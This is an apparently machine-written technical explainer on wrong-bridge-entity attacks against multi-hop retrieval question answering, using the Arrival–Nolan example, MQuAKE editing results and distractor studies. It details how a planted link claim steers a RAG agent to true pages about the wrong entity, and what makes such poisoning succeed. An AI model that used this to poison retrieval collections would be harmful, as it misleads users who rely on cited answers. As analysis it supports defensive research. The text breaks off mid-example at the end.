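# Substituting a wrong bridge entity in multi-hop retrieval question answering

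## Bridge entities and how a wrong one changes the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a document collection as well as its memory (what it learned in training). Some questions need several lookups in a row. For example, finding the capital of the country where a film's director was born requires first identifying the director, then the country, then its capital. Researchers call this a multi-hop question and each lookup a hop. The bridge entity is the person, place, organization or thing that one hop finds and the next hop starts from.

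If someone adds a passage naming the wrong director to the collection, the system's later lookups retrieve genuine pages about the wrong person. It then reaches a wrong answer, even though nearly all the facts it used are true and all of them can be cited.

### Fetching once and searching in rounds

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic form of RAG. A retriever turns the question and every text in the collection into vectors (lists of numbers) and picks the few texts whose vectors are most similar to the question's. The language model then receives the question and those texts and writes an answer. The retriever therefore chooses what the model will read before the model has worked anything out.

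Retrieving every passage before reading any works for "Who directed *Arrival*?" but works badly for multi-hop questions. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) gives the example of a question about when the show that Skeet Ulrich currently stars in premiered. The answer is on the page for *Riverdale*, but the question doesn't name the show, and the page may have little in common with the question's wording. The retriever needs a passage that links Ulrich to *Riverdale* before it can search for the show's page.

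Retrieval agents get around this by searching repeatedly. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, describes a loop in which the agent keeps a working memory that initially holds only the user's question. The agent writes a query, adds the results to the memory, and uses everything there to write its next query, until it decides to stop and answer. A name that the agent accepts in the first round is therefore still in memory when it writes the second query.

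A wrong bridge entity affects the two designs very differently. A single fetch may well retrieve a false sentence about the director of *Arrival*, but it probably won't retrieve the pages about the false director's birthplace, because the question mentions neither him nor his country. The model would have to fill in the rest from memory. An agent, by contrast, retrieves those pages itself.

The term "bridge entity" goes back at least to Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, a set of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about pairs of Wikipedia articles. In their example, which asks when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born, the bridge entity is Thom Yorke. They classified 100 of the questions by hand and found that 42% required the reader to identify a bridge entity before starting the next hop. Others asked the reader to compare two entities, such as whether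 Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more teams. These comparison questions name both entities, so they have no bridge entity to replace.

### The *Arrival* example

One example is the question "What is the capital of the country where the director of the film *Arrival* was born?" The director, Denis Villeneuve, was born in Gentilly, Quebec, Canada, so the answer is Ottawa. The link claim is the statement that identifies the bridge entity, here "Denis Villeneuve directed *Arrival*".

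A compact notation makes the structure easier to see. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, treat a relation as a function that takes one entity and returns another. In their example, *singer* applied to "Superstition" gives Stevie Wonder, and *mother* applied to Stevie Wonder gives Lula, so the two-hop question is mother(singer("Superstition")). The *Arrival* question has one more layer:

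r3(r2(r1(e0)))

Here e0 is the film, r1 returns a film's director, r2 returns a person's country of birth and r3 returns a country's capital. Working from the inside out:

- r1(*Arrival*) = Denis Villeneuve
- r2(Denis Villeneuve) = Canada
- r3(Canada) = Ottawa

The notation assumes that each relation has a single value. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues use only facts whose object is the only or best-known one. A film with two directors would need two chains, but *Arrival* has one director, so the question has one chain.

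Now someone puts a passage into the collection with the sentence "Christopher Nolan directed the 2016 film *Arrival*". If the system accepts it, the chain becomes:

- r1(*Arrival*) = Christopher Nolan (false)
- r2(Christopher Nolan) = United Kingdom (true)
- r3(United Kingdom) = London (true)

The functions r2 and r3 are the same as before, but their inputs are different. A reader who looks up Nolan's birthplace will find that he was born in Westminster. A text that someone adds to a collection to change an answer is usually called a planted passage, and the one here need not mention Britain or London.

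Canada is a bridge entity too, because the second hop finds it and the third hop starts from it. A false claim about Villeneuve's birthplace would therefore also be a wrong link, but it would misdirect only the last lookup, while a false claim about the director would misdirect the last two.

Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, define the answer to a multi-hop question as one that two or more texts from the collection together logically imply. Before the false passage is planted, the only such set is the pages on *Arrival*, Villeneuve and Canada, which imply Ottawa. The planted passage forms a second set with the pages on Nolan and the United Kingdom, and this set implies London. Both answers then satisfy the definition, so logical support from the collection is not enough to distinguish the two chains. This is not a defect in the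 definition, which was written for collections of true text.

### A wrong bridge and a wrong answer are different things

If the planted passage had wrongly named James Cameron as the director of *Arrival*, the system would still have reached the correct answer, Ottawa, because Cameron was also born in Canada. In other cases, a system correctly identifies Villeneuve but makes an error at a later hop and gives the wrong answer.

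| Director the system settles on | Country | Capital it gives | Right bridge? | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denis Villeneuve | Canada | Ottawa | yes | yes |
| Christopher Nolan | United Kingdom | London | no | no |
| James Cameron | Canada | Ottawa | no | yes |
| Denis Villeneuve | Canada | Toronto | yes | no |

If b is the true bridge, b′ is the wrong one, and the later hops are correct, the answer changes only when r3(r2(b′)) differs from r3(r2(b)). How often it differs depends on the later relations. Countries seldom share a capital, so in this question it depends on how many directors come from Canada. If the question asked for the continent instead, a wrong director born in the United States or Mexico would also leave the answer unchanged. If it asked for the director's date of birth, almost any wrong director would change the answer. Two experiments could therefore produce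 wrong bridges at the same rate but wrong answers at very different rates, just because they used different questions.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Salience Induction against Multi-Hop RAG Agents*, counted wrong searches and changed answers separately. They took 144 three-hop questions that an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had answered correctly, edited the documents it would read, and asked the questions again. The agent searched for a wrong entity in 120 cases (83.3%), and its final answer changed in 91 (63.2%). At least 29 of the wrong searches did not change the answer, either because the wrong entity led to the same answer or because the agent recovered. The 120 cases count a search for any entity off the correct route, so they may include some that are not wrong bridges in the sense used here. In 75 cases the agent searched for the specific wrong entity that the attack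 had selected.

Most scoring checks only the final answer. Exact match (EM) gives credit when the answer is identical to the reference answer, and F1 measures how many words the two share. The James Cameron chain gets full marks under either score. One remedy is to ask about each hop separately. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) does this by splitting HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions, each with its own answer. For *Arrival*, that would mean asking who directed the film and scoring that answer by itself.

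Attack success rate (ASR), the share of test questions on which a manipulation succeeds, is ambiguous in the same way because papers define success differently. Zhou and colleagues count a search for the wrong entity as success. Zou and colleagues, who plant the wrong final answer directly, count the appearance of that answer, and they reach 90% with five planted texts per question. The two percentages measure different events, so they can't be ranked against each other.

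### What the manipulation requires

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a planted text: the retriever must return it, and the model must give the intended answer when it reads only that text. For a wrong-bridge passage, the second condition has to apply to the hop rather than the full question. Given the passage and the question "Who directed *Arrival*?", the model must reply with the wrong name. The passage need not produce the final answer by itself, since a sentence about who directed *Arrival* contains no capital city. The chain also requires the wrong entity to be of the right type and to have genuine pages about it.

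Retrieval is the first step, and experimenters often assume it succeeds. In the main test of Zhou and colleagues, for example, the agent asks for an entity and the test system returns documents with a matching title. Success rates from such tests apply only when the passage is retrieved. To estimate the chance of a wrong answer in a working system, one has to multiply the success rate by the chance that the passage is retrieved and by the chance that the wrong bridge changes the answer.

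Then the model has to accept the false link claim over its own memory. Jeripity Venkata, an independent researcher, tested this in the preprint *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), using sentences much like the one about Nolan. Most of the 450 test facts were about the directors, authors or genres of creative works, and each false sentence substituted another entity of the same kind. When the false sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the model gave its own answer first and was then shown the false sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. In this second setup, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence less often for famous subjects, on 53.8% of facts about the most-viewed Wikipedia subjects and 84.6% of those about the least-viewed.

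An ordinary RAG system is closer to the first arrangement, because the model receives the passages before it has committed to anything. Instructions also matter. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models in the study to answer from their own knowledge, they followed the false sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. RAG systems usually instruct the model to answer from the retrieved passages instead.

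These rates still overstate the effect a planted passage could have in a full collection, because the test put no true passage next to the false one. The genuine page on *Arrival* names Villeneuve, and an agent searching for the director will probably see both that page and the planted passage. Earlier work that Jeripity Venkata reviews found that models given conflicting passages tend to follow the one that matches what they learned in training, which favours the true passage for a well-known film. *Arrival* is a clear example, but a planted passage would probably work better on an obscure film whose director the model learned little about.

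The wrong entity also has to be of the right type. *RAG Safety* (2025) illustrates this with the question of which country *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed in. If the false answer were a person or an event, the model would probably reject it based on its own knowledge, even after retrieving it. In the middle of a chain, an entity of the wrong type would also stall the search. For example, if r2 is "country of birth", it would return nothing for a film studio.

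Finally, the collection must contain genuine pages about the wrong bridge entity that state the fact needed for the next hop. Nolan meets this condition. An invented director does not, and neither does a real one whose birthplace nobody has recorded. In those cases, the agent would find nothing and might search for the director again, which could lead it to the true passage. If the wrong bridge is famous, the later evidence is already in the collection, so the person who planted the passage doesn't need to write anything more.

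### The strict definition and three departures from it

In a strict wrong-bridge substitution, the document collection contains exactly one false statement, a link claim. That claim leads the model to mistake another entity of the right type for the bridge. Every fact the system uses afterwards comes from genuine text and is true of that other entity. The Nolan chain fits this definition. Published experiments come close to it but differ in three ways, and some differ in more than one.

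Some experiments also invent the later facts. For *Arrival*, this would mean making up both a director and a biography, so that planted text also supplies the facts after the first hop. *InceptionRAG* (2026) takes this approach, inventing an entity of the same type as the real one. Such experiments can show that a model will follow a false chain, but they reveal less about how genuine pages come to support a wrong answer, because the decisive later fact is also planted.

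Some misleading passages contain no false statements. Zhou and colleagues rearrange and re-emphasize true sentences, and add other true ones, until the model picks the wrong entity for the role the question asks about, a choice called binding. For example, a page on *Arrival* might open with an accurate comparison to Nolan's films and mention Villeneuve only near the bottom. If the model then took Nolan to be the director, checking the page for false claims would not reveal the error.

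The attack in *RAG Safety* targets a knowledge graph instead of text. A knowledge graph is a database that stores each fact as a triple of entity, relation and entity, and the attack inserts false triples into it. A false link claim would be a single triple, such as (*Arrival*, director, Christopher Nolan), without the surrounding prose that might make a reader doubt a planted passage.

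## A changed fact followed by unchanged ones: the MQuAKE editing tests

Researchers in knowledge editing try to change single facts in a language model without retraining it. Each change should also carry through to the answers that depend on it. For example, a model that has learned that Rishi Sunak is the UK's prime minister should also update its answer when asked who is married to the prime minister. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark for this, made up of multi-hop questions in which one or more links have been changed. The system should give the answer that follows from the changes.

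When the change affects a single early link, the item has the same logical form as a strict wrong-bridge substitution, because one link has a new value and the later links keep their real ones. But the scoring is reversed, because the correct answer in an editing test is the one that someone planting a false passage would want.

### One item, hop by hop

*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the benchmark, works through an item about the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen. The question is who created the official language of the place where he worked. The edit is "The official language of Helsinki is Black Speech". Black Speech is a language from *The Lord of the Rings*.

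| Hop | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Where did Vanhanen work? | Helsinki | Helsinki |
| What is the official language there? | Finnish | Black Speech |
| Who created that language? | Mikael Agricola | J. R. R. Tolkien |

Tolkien created Black Speech, so only the second step is false. The wrong bridge entity is also of the expected type, since Black Speech is a language.

The benchmark has two parts. MQuAKE-CF contains 9,218 items with invented changes like this one, and MQuAKE-T contains 1,868 items with real changes. Most researchers test on CF-3K, a sample of 3,000 CF items with equal numbers of two-, three- and four-hop items.

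Many CF-3K items don't fit the strict definition. Only 1,093 have a single edit, and in 1,065 the edits cover every link in the chain. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, also found 1,852 items in which an edit states the final answer. A system can answer those correctly by repeating the edit, so an overall CF-3K score gives only a little information about wrong bridges.

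### How MeLLo uses a stored edit

The MQuAKE team also proposed a method, MeLLo, which leaves the model's weights alone and keeps the edits as sentences in a searchable store. It works in a loop:

1. The model writes the first sub-question.
2. It drafts an answer from memory.
3. A retriever fetches the stored edit that is most similar to the sub-question.
4. The model checks whether the edit contradicts the draft. If it does, the model takes the edit's answer, and otherwise it keeps the draft.
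5. The model puts that answer into the next sub-question and repeats the steps until it reaches the end of the chain.

The worked example in *MQuAKE* is a question about the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's husband is a citizen. The model correctly names Jared Kushner and drafts "United States" as his country. The store contains the false statement that Kushner is a citizen of Canada, so the model switches to Canada. It then answers Ottawa, the real capital of Canada.

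Step 3 returns the nearest edit even when no edit is relevant, which can produce a wrong bridge by accident. In a case that Zhong and colleagues describe, the question asks for the capital of the country where the film *Premam* originated. The model correctly drafts India, but the nearest stored edit is that Carnatic music was created in Poland. The model changes its answer to Poland and then generates a subquestion about the Polish capital, although the edit is unrelated to the film.

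Their own method, GWalk, avoids most such mistakes by storing each edit as a knowledge-graph triple. It looks for an edit with a matching subject and relation, and keeps the model's own answer if it finds none.

### Changing the weights or storing the edit

Methods that write the new fact into the model's weights, of which ROME is the best known, do badly on these questions. GPT-J, an older open model, correctly answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions before editing and 7.4% after editing with ROME, according to the 2024 revision of *MQuAKE*. (The original figures were 43.4% and 7.6%.) The edited models could often answer a paraphrased question about the edited fact, but they failed when they had to use the fact as a step towards another answer.

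Stored edits do better, but the margin depends on the method. In Wu and colleagues' comparison on CF-3K with the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, ROME averaged 8.8% and RAE, which retrieves edits, averaged 72.6%. MeLLo reached only 38.7% even with the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and its score without distractors fell from 80.9% on two-hop questions to 9.3% on four-hop ones. A longer chain gives MeLLo more chances to split the question badly or fetch the wrong edit.

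Planted passages are much more like stored edits than changed weights, because the model reads them when it answers. The low scores for weight editing are therefore no reason to think a planted link claim would fail.

RippleEdit, another editing benchmark, most closely matches the strict definition. Zhong and colleagues ran the methods on it with Llama-2-7b-chat. All its questions have two hops, and they scored edits to the first hop, which change the bridge but not the last fact, separately from edits to the second. With one edit in the store, GWalk answered 76% to 86% of the first-hop questions as the edit required, depending on the subset, and MeLLo answered 40% to 50%. MeLLo did much better (68% to 80%) when the edit was to the second hop, where the edit itself supplies the answer.

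### The audit and the corrected edition

The audit found that edits for one item often change the right answer to another. One item's edit makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a citizen of the United States. In a second item, the question is which continent his country is in, and the listed answer is "Asia". If both items use the same store, a system that applies the edit properly will answer "North America", and the benchmark will mark it wrong.

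The number of affected items depends on how many items the experimenter edits at once. When the store held edits for all 3,000 CF-3K items, Zhong and colleagues found that 998 of them, or 33%, were affected. When it held edits for only 100 items, 67% of CF-3K and 76% of MQuAKE-T were affected, and nearly all of these were unedited questions. Most earlier experimenters had scored only the edited items, so the 33% matters more for their published results than the 76%.

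They also found that in 672 CF-3K items, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. One question is supposed to be about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but is only about Mohler's religion, which leaves out the bridge entity.

MQuAKE-Remastered, the corrected edition, rewrites the questions and adds a tool that hides conflicting edits from the store for each question. Edits can't be hidden once they are in a model's weights, so it also provides a selection of 6,334 items whose edits don't interfere with each other. Some researchers have simply dropped the 998 items, which leaves the 2,002 used in *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (2025).

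The corrections matter most for the stronger methods. With all 3,000 items edited, GWalk on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 39.6% on the old data to 71.5% on the new. With 1,000 items edited, MeLLo on Vicuna-7B rose only from 14.4% to 14.6%. Weight editing still did badly, with ROME below 1% on the 6,334-item set. But storing the edits did not guarantee a better score than weight editing. With every item edited, MeLLo on Vicuna-7B scored 6.8%, slightly below the weight-editing method MEND at 7.2%, while GWalk scored 56.6%.

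A planted passage can cause similar spillover between items. Its false link claim can misdirect every question whose chain passes through it, including questions that the person who planted it never thought of. The audit's percentages overstate how often this would happen elsewhere, because MQuAKE draws all its questions from just 37 relations and the most common fifth of entities, so they overlap much more than an ordinary set of questions would.

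### Results from 2025 and 2026

Wu and colleagues report the highest CF-3K score among the recent results considered here, 90.2% for Reason-KE. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to acknowledge the edits it receives, select the relevant ones, apply them and reason to an answer. The score averages results from tests with and without irrelevant edits.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the test leaves out retrieval because the model receives the edits it needs with the question. Second, the training data came from the 9,218-item MQuAKE-CF. Wu and colleagues state that MQuAKE-CF and CF-3K have no items in common, but Zhong and colleagues describe CF-3K as a subset of MQuAKE-CF. If Zhong and colleagues are right, the model may have trained on its test questions.

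*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports 85.3% for an edited Llama-3.1 on MQuAKE-T. But newer models already contain many of the "new" facts. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 60.8% of the two-hop questions correctly before editing. A high score on this set therefore no longer shows that a model has followed a statement that contradicts its memory.

Other researchers score the intermediate answers as well as the final one. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced hop-wise accuracy, which gives credit only if every intermediate answer is right. On this measure, *HyperPatch* (Chan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports relative gains of 96% on MQuAKE-CF and 21% on MQuAKE-T over the strongest competing method. Because these gains are relative, they can't be compared with the accuracies above. Researchers are also starting to use the corrected edition, for example in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing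 via Preference Optimization* (2026).

### Would the same system follow a falsehood?

A correction and a false link claim can look identical. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of telling a model that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 World Cup final. A model trained before the match still has Argentina stored as champions and should accept the update, but the sentence alone doesn't show whether the result is real. A model that accepts true statements contradicting its memory will presumably also accept false ones of the same form.

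MQuAKE-CF supports this directly because its edits are false, such as the claim that people in Helsinki speak Black Speech. A system that scores well on it has worked out the consequences of hundreds of invented statements.

The two halves of the benchmark differ in difficulty as well as in whether their edits are true, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of truth. With one item edited at a time, MeLLo on Vicuna-7B scored 84.4% on the true changes in MQuAKE-T and 20.3% on the false ones in CF-3K. But every T item has only one edit, and about three quarters have two hops. GWalk also does better on T, with 84.0% against 70.6% for Llama-3-8B when all items are edited, even though it applies a matching edit without having the model judge whether it is plausible. At least part of the gap probably comes from the shorter chains.

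The argument is weaker when applied to ordinary RAG. An editing system treats its store as authoritative. MeLLo resolves every contradiction it detects in favour of the edit, GWalk overwrites the model's answer automatically, and Reason-KE trains the model to accept what it receives. Their scores measure how well a system finds a change and works out its consequences, assuming that it should accept the change. In ordinary RAG, the usual instruction to answer from the retrieved passages gives a planted passage some authority, but no more than it gives any other retrieved passage.

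The second difference is that MeLLo and GWalk store only edits. The store has no sentence giving Helsinki's official language as Finnish, so the old fact remains only in the model's memory. A document collection would normally contain that sentence. Zhong and colleagues even treated competing statements in the benchmark as errors. When they found one edit with Nintendo as the maker of the Ford Mustang and two with Fiat, they changed the Nintendo edit to match.

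The editing scores are therefore good evidence that a system will carry a wrong bridge through to the end of a chain once it has accepted it, but much weaker evidence that a RAG system will accept it. They also don't show a case where genuine pages support the result, because in MeLLo and GWalk the unchanged facts come from the model's memory.

### When a model trusts the passage over its memory

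Whether a model accepts a false statement in its prompt depends partly on how well it knows the true fact. Fouilhé and colleagues ran a test much like Jeripity Venkata's on 31 open models, from GPT-2 to Qwen3-32B. In a typical prompt, they stated that the capital of Poland was London and then asked for the capital of Poland. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets for five other relations.

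On average, the models gave the remembered answer for 58% of official languages, 30% of capitals, 18% of book authors and 7% of company founders. The low figures partly reflect missing knowledge. GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models couldn't name any of the books' authors even without a false statement.

Larger models answered from memory more often. 17 of the 31 models also did so more often when the country's name was more common, which fits the idea that a model is more likely to answer from memory when the subject appeared often in its training data. But name frequency had no such effect on Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may retain even rare subjects firmly, or that the study's measure of how common a name is may not match the training data. Countries are also a poor test of obscurity, since few are as little known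 as a minor film.

Fame may not be the best predictor of whether a model accepts a false claim. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predicted persuasion better than popularity did. A film's director doesn't change, so by this measure models should accept a false claim about a director more readily than one about a prime minister.

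In *Task Matters* (2025), models relied more on their own knowledge when the conflicting passage was less plausible, at least on tasks that called for that knowledge. Many MQuAKE edits are absurd, such as the one that pairs Black Speech with Helsinki. Models would probably override a believable false director less often.

The wording around the claim can matter more than all of this. For Qwen3-14B, changing only the form of the question shifted the share of remembered answers by 95 percentage points. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the bare false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it, the probability of the false answer rose for all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. A planted passage would normally be fluent prose of this kind.

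Genuine text about the same subject had the opposite effect in the Pythia models. The experimenters placed a Wikipedia description of the country, with the capital's name removed, between the false sentence and the question. The models followed the false sentence less as the description grew longer. A page retrieved from a real collection would usually include the capital's name.

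## False chains placed beside the true one: the Maple Leaf Arena and CRiT-QA

MeLLo and GWalk never give a model a false statement alongside the true one. Other researchers have tested models on text that contains both the evidence for the right answer and extra passages that point to a wrong one. The extra passages describe something slightly different from the subject of the question, so they don't contradict the evidence, and a careful reader can rule them out.

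### An early test that removed the link

HotpotQA supplies ten paragraphs with each question. Two hold the evidence, and the other eight are distractors, which resemble the evidence but don't answer the question. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, suspected that models often reached the answer without using the first evidence paragraph. One question is about the title that IFFHS, a football statistics body, gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. Only one paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote that year, so a model can match the words and answer "World's Best Goalkeeper" without working out that the father is Peter Schmeichel. Jiang and Bansal found a shortcut like this in 26 of 50 bridge questions.

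To block the shortcut, they added passages with a rival answer. In their example, the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), and the question is where that company has its headquarters. The correct answer is Mumbai. They added a copy of the TCS page with "Mumbai" changed to "Delhi".

This created a second valid chain, from Warrier to TCS to Delhi, so the question had two answers. They therefore replaced the bridge entity as well, with a title picked at random from the dataset. The resulting passage describes "Valencia Street Circuit Limited" as an Indian IT company with its headquarters in "Delhi, Maharashtra". Nothing connects Warrier to that company, so Mumbai is again the only right answer.

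A wrong-bridge substitution would instead leave the company pages unchanged and supply a false connection, for example that Warrier worked at Infosys. The genuine Infosys page would then give Bengaluru. The Valencia passage can mislead only a model that skips the first hop, because a model that begins by finding Warrier's employer does not need it.

Many models of the time did skip it. When Jiang and Bansal added four such passages for each evidence paragraph containing the answer, a standard model's exact-match score fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. In 96.3% of the questions it newly got wrong, its answer included text from an added passage. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 altered items by hand and found none in which the fake answer contradicted the real one.

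Training on altered examples largely solved the problem. The best model then scored 46.9% on the altered questions and 47.1% on the originals. Training a model to name the bridge entity before answering also helped. One design, which had seen no altered examples, scored 34.7% on the altered questions with this extra training and 31.8% without it.

Five years later, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested three large language models on 2,000 of the altered questions in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* and found that the added passages did not lower F1. It stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral-8x7B and rose slightly for two sizes of Llama 2. They thought the added passages were too isolated because those passages shared no named entity with the other paragraphs. Their own false passages start from an entity in the question and lead from one to the next.

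### The Maple Leaf Arena

In the worked example, the question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. One genuine paragraph gives the arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and another gives its seating capacity as 3,677.

The first false passage places the team's *playoff* games at the Maple Leaf Arena, which does not exist. In the second, the arena holds 4,500 spectators. A model that fails to distinguish home games from playoff games will take the Maple Leaf Arena as the bridge entity and answer 4,500.

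Bhuiya and colleagues produced such pairs largely automatically:

1. They took HotpotQA questions that people had already split into two sub-questions.
2. Grammar rules picked out the thing that a sub-question was about ("arena") and a detail elsewhere in it ("home").
3. A language model replaced the detail with a plausible alternative ("playoff").
4. GPT-4 invented an answer to the altered first sub-question, carried it into the second, invented an answer to that too, and wrote an encyclopedia-style passage for each.
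5. The two passages took the places of two ordinary distractors, so the model still received ten paragraphs.

The detail in step 2 can also be a name. Another question is about who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game developed by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes made the remake. The false passages change the developer to Atari, which leads to *Road Blaster* and a remake by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered "Adam Dawes" from the genuine paragraphs and "Jonathan Fields" after the false ones were added.

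The method yielded 547 items with a changed name and 132 with a changed ordinary word, which the paper calls "other". The experimenters read 100 of the name items and found no contradictions. They read all 132 "other" items and removed 13 in which a false passage contradicted the genuine text. The false passages averaged 81 words and the genuine ones 96, so extra length doesn't explain the models' errors.

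The Maineiacs item is less clear-cut than the rest of the method suggests. A hockey team normally plays some playoff games at home, so a reader might reasonably wonder whether the Maple Leaf Arena was also a home rink. The genuine paragraph settles this with the words "home games".

### How much each model lost

Every model did worse when false passages were added, and four false passages lowered F1 more than two did. The table gives F1 before and after the passages were added. The two-passage and four-passage tests used different sets of questions, so their starting scores differ.

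| Model | Two false passages | Four false passages | Relative loss with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 47.6 → 36.5 | 40.9 → 26.1 | 36% |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.1 → 53.9 | 72.7 → 51.3 | 29% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 67.9 → 50.1 | 68.7 → 43.4 | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.6 → 56.0 | 78.5 → 43.1 | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 87.1 → 79.9 | 91.1 → 77.0 | 15% |

The paper's headline figure, a relative loss of up to 45%, matches GPT-3.5's result with four false passages. Across all its items, GPT-3.5 lost 32%. GPT-4 lost much less, but the experimenters tested it on only 250 examples to save money, all with changed names.

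More elaborate prompting helped little. Self-consistency has a model answer the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. It raised Llama-2-13B's F1 on a set of altered questions from 20.4 to 23.9 and Llama-2-70B's from 34.4 to 36.0. Adding explicit instructions to the prompt raised the smaller model's score by about one point and lowered the larger one's by nearly five.

The breakdown by type of change is hard to use because its two columns appear to be swapped. As printed, Llama-2-13B loses 19.5 points on name items and 10.0 on the others, but there are four times as many name items, and the overall averages only make sense with the columns reversed. If so, changing an ordinary word such as "home" misled this model more than changing a name. The other models showed no statistically significant difference between the two types.

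### Was the false bridge to blame?

A fall in F1 doesn't show that a model followed the false chain. Bhuiya and colleagues told the models to write out an answer to each sub-question, so they could have counted how often "Maple Leaf Arena" appeared as the first answer. But they report only scores for the final answer, and don't say how many wrong answers matched those in the false passages.

Two comparisons give indirect evidence. In one, the experimenters mixed passages from different pairs, so the entity in the first false passage did not appear in the second. If the false chain alone caused the loss, breaking it should have removed the loss.

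| Model | F1 points lost, connected passages | F1 points lost, unconnected passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 15.2 | 7.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 15.6 | 12.8 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 |

Only Llama-2-13B recovered more than half of its loss. The two other open models recovered less than half, and GPT-3.5 did slightly worse when the passages were unconnected.

In the second comparison, all the false passages came from the second sub-question. For the Maineiacs, these would be passages about the seating of various arenas, none of them linked to the team. The four models still lost between 7.7 and 16.1 points, compared with 12.0 to 24.4 when the passages also covered the first sub-question. Like the older models that accepted Delhi, a model that answers from one of these passages makes the mistake of using a fact of the right kind without checking which entity it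 describes.

Some HotpotQA questions barely require the bridge. Llama-2-13B scored an F1 of 68.7 on ordinary questions and still scored 44.2 on a set from which researchers had removed the paragraph leading to the bridge. A false passage about the first hop has little effect on a model that doesn't use that hop. The F1 losses therefore combine at least two errors, only one of which is a wrong bridge.

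In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a mechanism that could produce the other error. They gave three small base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, short texts of the form "A is the father of B, B is the father of C" and had them name A's grandchild. The models could do this when the text described one family, but when it also described a second, unrelated family (D, E and F), they picked more or less at random between C and F.

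To see how this happens, they trained a tiny network on strings of symbols containing five such chains and examined it at intervals. Each chain's bridge appears twice, as the result of the first hop and as the start of the second, while the chain's end appears only once, as a result. After about 400 training steps, the network had learned to cancel out anything that appeared in both positions, and it guessed among the five remaining chain ends without using the entity in the question to pick the right chain.

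After about 800 training steps, the model's accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. It had begun to look up the starting entity's bridge and then use that bridge to look up the end entity. Guo and colleagues report that very little fine-tuning also taught the larger models a correct method.

A model that guesses in the first way could answer 4,500 because that number is at the end of a chain, without concluding that the Maineiacs' home was the Maple Leaf Arena. This can only be part of the explanation for the F1 losses, because the models in the hockey test wrote out their intermediate answers, which should lead them to work through the hops in order.

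### Human readers

Bhuiya and colleagues gave 49 of their items to five people with at least a college-level education. For each question, the participants saw the relevant sentences from the genuine and false passages and chose among four or five answers. They could also report that the two sources contradicted each other.

On average, the five people answered 70.6% of the questions correctly. Their pooled answers scored 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. The experimenters conclude that the false passages are not a problem for human readers and note that the pooled results are close to human results on ordinary HotpotQA questions.

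That conclusion is a little generous. The average participant missed about three questions in ten, even though the experimenters had already picked out the relevant sentences, and some participants described the task as "a bit tricky". Nobody answered the same questions without the false sentences, so the study can't show how much those sentences lowered accuracy. No model took the multiple-choice version, so people and models can't be compared directly. Some of the misses may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as wrong whenever the participant had reported a contradiction.

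The study supports the narrower claim that the items have a right answer which people can find. Two of the five participants reported a contradiction in the same five questions, and no more than two reported one in any question. The experimenters reread those five questions and found a real contradiction in one.

### CRiT-QA: invented facts and a false chain for every hop

*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) tried to prevent models from relying on either shortcuts or memory. It started from *MuSiQue* (2021), a dataset that joins single questions into chains of two, three or four hops. *MuSiQue* had already screened out many shortcuts by hiding the name of the bridge in each second question and dropping the question if models could still answer it, which left only 26.5% of the second questions.

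Yun and colleagues kept the wording of each multi-hop question but had a language model invent a new answer for every hop and rewrite the evidence to match. The correct answer is therefore the one that follows from the rewritten text. Without any text, both models they tested scored an EM of zero, as expected with invented answers.

They then added false chains, one for each hop. A three-hop question has three of them. The first leaves the correct chain at the first hop, the second at the second and the third at the last. Each wrong entity is of the same type as the one it stands in for, but a different relation leads to it. For the *Arrival* question, an item of this kind might look like this:

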